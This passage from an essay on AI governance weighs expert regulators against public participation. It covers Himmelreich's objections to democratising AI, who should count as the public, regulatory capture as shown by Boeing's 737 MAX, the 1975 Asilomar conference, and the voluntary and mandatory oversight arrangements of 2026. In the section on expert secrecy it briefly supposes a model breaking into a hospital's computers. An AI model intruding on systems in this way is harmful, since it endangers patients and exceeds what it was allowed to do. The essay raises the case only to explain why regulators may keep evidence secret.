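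| Who bears the risk | Mainly the patient | Users and people who never chose to use it |
| Who helps the user decide | A doctor or pharmacist | Usually nobody |

Governments could adopt some of the parts of medicine regulation that AI lacks, such as requiring permission before release and a new review after a major change. Amodei's proposal for a regulator that can block a model would be a step towards this. But governments cannot run a trial in which half of society gets the model and the other half is unaffected by it. The comparison with medicines therefore works better for AI with a narrow purpose, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, than for the models whose risks are in dispute.

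### Himmelreich's objections

If expert regulators can answer to the public through elected governments, the public may not need a larger role in decisions about AI. *Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) raises five objections to involving more people, more directly, in more of these decisions.

Himmelreich's first argument is that AI creates no special need for democratic legitimation. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out the reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation could justify it, but Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these. For instance, a court that uses software to decide who stays in jail could already jail people without it.

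Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces in a broader sense, because hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it and people cannot opt out. This argument is too broad, since people cannot opt out of electricity or bookkeeping either. Wielinga and Buijsman have a better answer, accepting that pervasive effects call for democratic control and pointing out that search engines and social networks could not have such effects without their algorithms. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) adds that private power over jobs, loans and healthcare also needs legitimation, though the method should suit the kind of power and the burden of the process. A company might therefore need public authorisation for a chatbot without having to hold a vote on every change.

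Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing institutions. Gaps in the law weaken this objection, but supporters of participation concede part of it. *Power to the People?* (2022) accepts that participation is not the best way to make decisions that belong to democratic institutions and the law.

Participation also demands resources, which Himmelreich argues makes it unjust. The most marginalised people have the least time, money and freedom to organise, so others would dominate the process. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and involving them in how AI is governed rather than how it is designed. People who help to improve a product may be doing unpaid work for its owner, whereas helping to govern it gives them some control over how it affects them.

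*The urban right to AI* (2026) answers that cities already pay to consult residents about physical infrastructure and could do the same for AI, spending more where the risks are greater. It also says the cost of consultation should be weighed against the cost of harmful systems. That comparison favours participation only if participation would have prevented the harm, which is hard to show. *Power to the People?* admits that the benefits of participation are difficult to measure and attribute.

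His fourth objection is that the call for participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own. For example, a public meeting might spend the whole evening on a chatbot's political bias and never reach its effect on patients. An essay from Publix discusses a related worry, that democracies move slowly, change course capriciously and may ignore expertise. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents decide on objectives, limits and acceptable risks, and that experts work within them. Residents would not have to do the engineering, but they would still depend on experts to tell them how large the risks were.

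Finally, Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. If a hiring algorithm discriminates against a minority, a majority may vote to keep it. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is not enough, but they expect participation to help if the process effectively represents disadvantaged groups. They accept that there may be better remedies. An obvious one is enforcing anti-discrimination law in court.

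Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so his argument does not defend experts who answer to nobody. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with him that more participation is not always better. They want representative groups to have real power, including the power to refuse a system before anyone develops it. They also want outside audits and a search for other ways to own AI.

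*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Both sides' positions in this dispute are compatible with the argument in *Democratising AI* (2023) that democratic control over AI takes precedence over wide access to it, because citizens may decide to limit access. A parliament that gave experts the power to withhold a model would therefore be acting more democratically than a company that released the model to everyone on its own authority.

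### Who should take part?

Anyone who wants the public to decide also has to say who counts as the public. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and two common answers to it give very different results for AI.

One answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that who this includes depends on how far a system's effects reach. A diagnostic tool affects a limited group, an algorithm used by a government may affect all its citizens, and ChatGPT affects people around the world. No company could give all of them an equal vote, and some have much more at stake than others. One person may lose her home, for example, while another only occasionally sees an AI-generated picture.

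The other answer includes only people whom the decision binds. If a state makes everyone report their health through an AI tool, its citizens have a strong claim to decide on the tool. But a company does not bind someone who receives a fraudulent message written with its chatbot, so this answer would exclude that person despite the harm.

Wielinga and Buijsman want the most exposed groups to have their own representatives, but leave open how to choose them. Voters may more readily accept people they have elected, while a lottery may produce a group that more closely resembles the population.

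The difficulty is smaller if people with different stakes have different rights. Citizens could control the law through elections, groups at particular risk could have seats on the body that reviews a system, and anyone the system harms, including foreigners, could have a right to complain. People abroad would still have less influence than citizens of the developer's country, and only agreements between governments could do much to reduce that gap.

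### The case against experts

Unequal influence is also a problem inside expert bodies. Companies have more money and technical knowledge than most regulators, and an official who hopes to work in the industry later may not want to offend it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei takes as his model, let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency a system that could push the aircraft's nose down, and that system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

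Congress investigated and the aircraft was grounded in the United States for 20 months, but this accountability came after the deaths. A regulator of AI would probably depend on developers even more, because they have the models, the computers and many of the people who understand them. *The urban right to AI* acknowledges that organised interests can also capture a citizens' panel, so participation does not remove this danger.

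Experts sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A public account of how a model broke into a hospital's computers could help someone else do the same. But if only the developer and its regulator can see the evidence, voters cannot tell whether the regulator judged it well. A committee of legislators with access to secret material could review the regulator's decisions, as such committees do with intelligence agencies, though voters would then have to trust the committee.

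Specialists may also miss the same things because they have similar training and ways of life. Inviting outsiders does not always help. Wielinga and Buijsman describe how a committee can admit people from a marginalised group and then dismiss what they say because it does not meet the committee's standards of evidence. For example, someone whom a fraud detection system has wrongly flagged several times may be unable to prove that any one case was unfair, even though the pattern is real.

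Experts can also make moral choices that look technical. Suppose a system checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. On a strict setting, it catches 90 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 500 honest people. On a cautious setting, it catches 60 and wrongly flags 50. An engineer can measure these results, but she can't determine from her training whether catching 30 more fraudulent claims is worth wrongly flagging 450 more honest people.

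Medicines regulators have faced such choices too. In the 1980s, Americans with AIDS protested that the FDA made them wait too long for new drugs. Scientists could estimate how uncertain a treatment was, but people who expected to die within a year or two were willing to accept more uncertainty than the agency allowed. The FDA created faster routes to approval and gave patient representatives a place in its advisory work. The experts kept their role, but patients changed what those experts counted as an acceptable risk.

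### Scientists governing themselves at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do about recombinant DNA. Many of them had already stopped their own experiments. Over a few days they sorted the experiments by estimated danger and matched each group with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a lab. They agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments and resume the others. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach.

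The scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, gave up work they wanted to do, and agreed on rules that a legislature would have needed much longer to write. They could also revise the rules as they learned more, and the NIH relaxed them over the following years.

But the organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and concentrated on whether the experiments could be done safely. Most of the people judging the risk wanted to continue the research. Residents near the laboratories had no part in the decision, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Cambridge's review board took up the residents' concerns the following year.

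Under Bovens's definition, a profession can act as a forum for its members, so the scientists were accountable to one another to some extent. The guidelines had force because a laboratory could lose its NIH grant for breaking them. Private companies that did not depend on these grants could ignore the guidelines, and the largest AI developers are private companies with their own money.

### The arrangements of 2026

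In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see what happens during training, before any release.

Bovens accepts that an actor can impose a duty on itself, as when it volunteers for an audit. A company that volunteers for evaluation is partly accountable, because the evaluators can ask questions and form a judgement. The arrangement is weaker on consequences. If an evaluator objects to a training run and the company continues anyway, any consequences depend on whether she may tell the public or a regulator. The company can also end a voluntary arrangement.

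Bovens distinguishes three purposes of accountability: helping an organisation learn, preventing abuses of power and giving citizens democratic control. Embedded evaluators are a promising way to help an organisation learn, but they give citizens no control unless an elected body receives their findings and can act on them.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump, which Associated Press reported under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promise might still suffer bad publicity or anger the president, which Bovens would count as consequences. But a president can overlook a breach by a company he favours,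 and a company that feared its competitors more than the president could leave the accord.

Illinois has made audits mandatory, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Companies cannot cancel this duty as they can the voluntary arrangements, so the Illinois law comes closest of the three to Bovens's definition.

Even a compulsory audit can fail if the auditor depends on the company. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and did not stop the fraud that led to Enron's collapse in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors. And an audit protects people from a dangerous model only if someone with the power to act on the findings reads them in time.

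Since the accord, Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors have called for stronger outside oversight, and Amodei later did the same, but these proposals do not yet make any company accountable. Jay Clayton's "Super Intelligence Force" makes a government official responsible for AI but does not by itself give the government power over the companies.

### Whom the public trusts

People in different countries disagree about whether their governments can regulate AI effectively. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to do so. Among Americans, 44% trusted their government to do so and 47% did not. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

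The reversal between Democrats and Republicans in Pew's 2026 survey suggests that Americans' trust in the government also depends on who governs. A regulator whose head changes with each president might therefore lose the trust of one party's supporters whenever the other party wins the presidency. Companies are not an obvious alternative, since Gallup found that young Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen sharply.

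In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI for safety, more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. This does not show that people want experts to decide which risks everyone should bear. Someone can want an independent scientist to test a model and an elected government to decide whether the company may release it. The outside auditors in the White House accord could test models, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to decide whether companies may release them.
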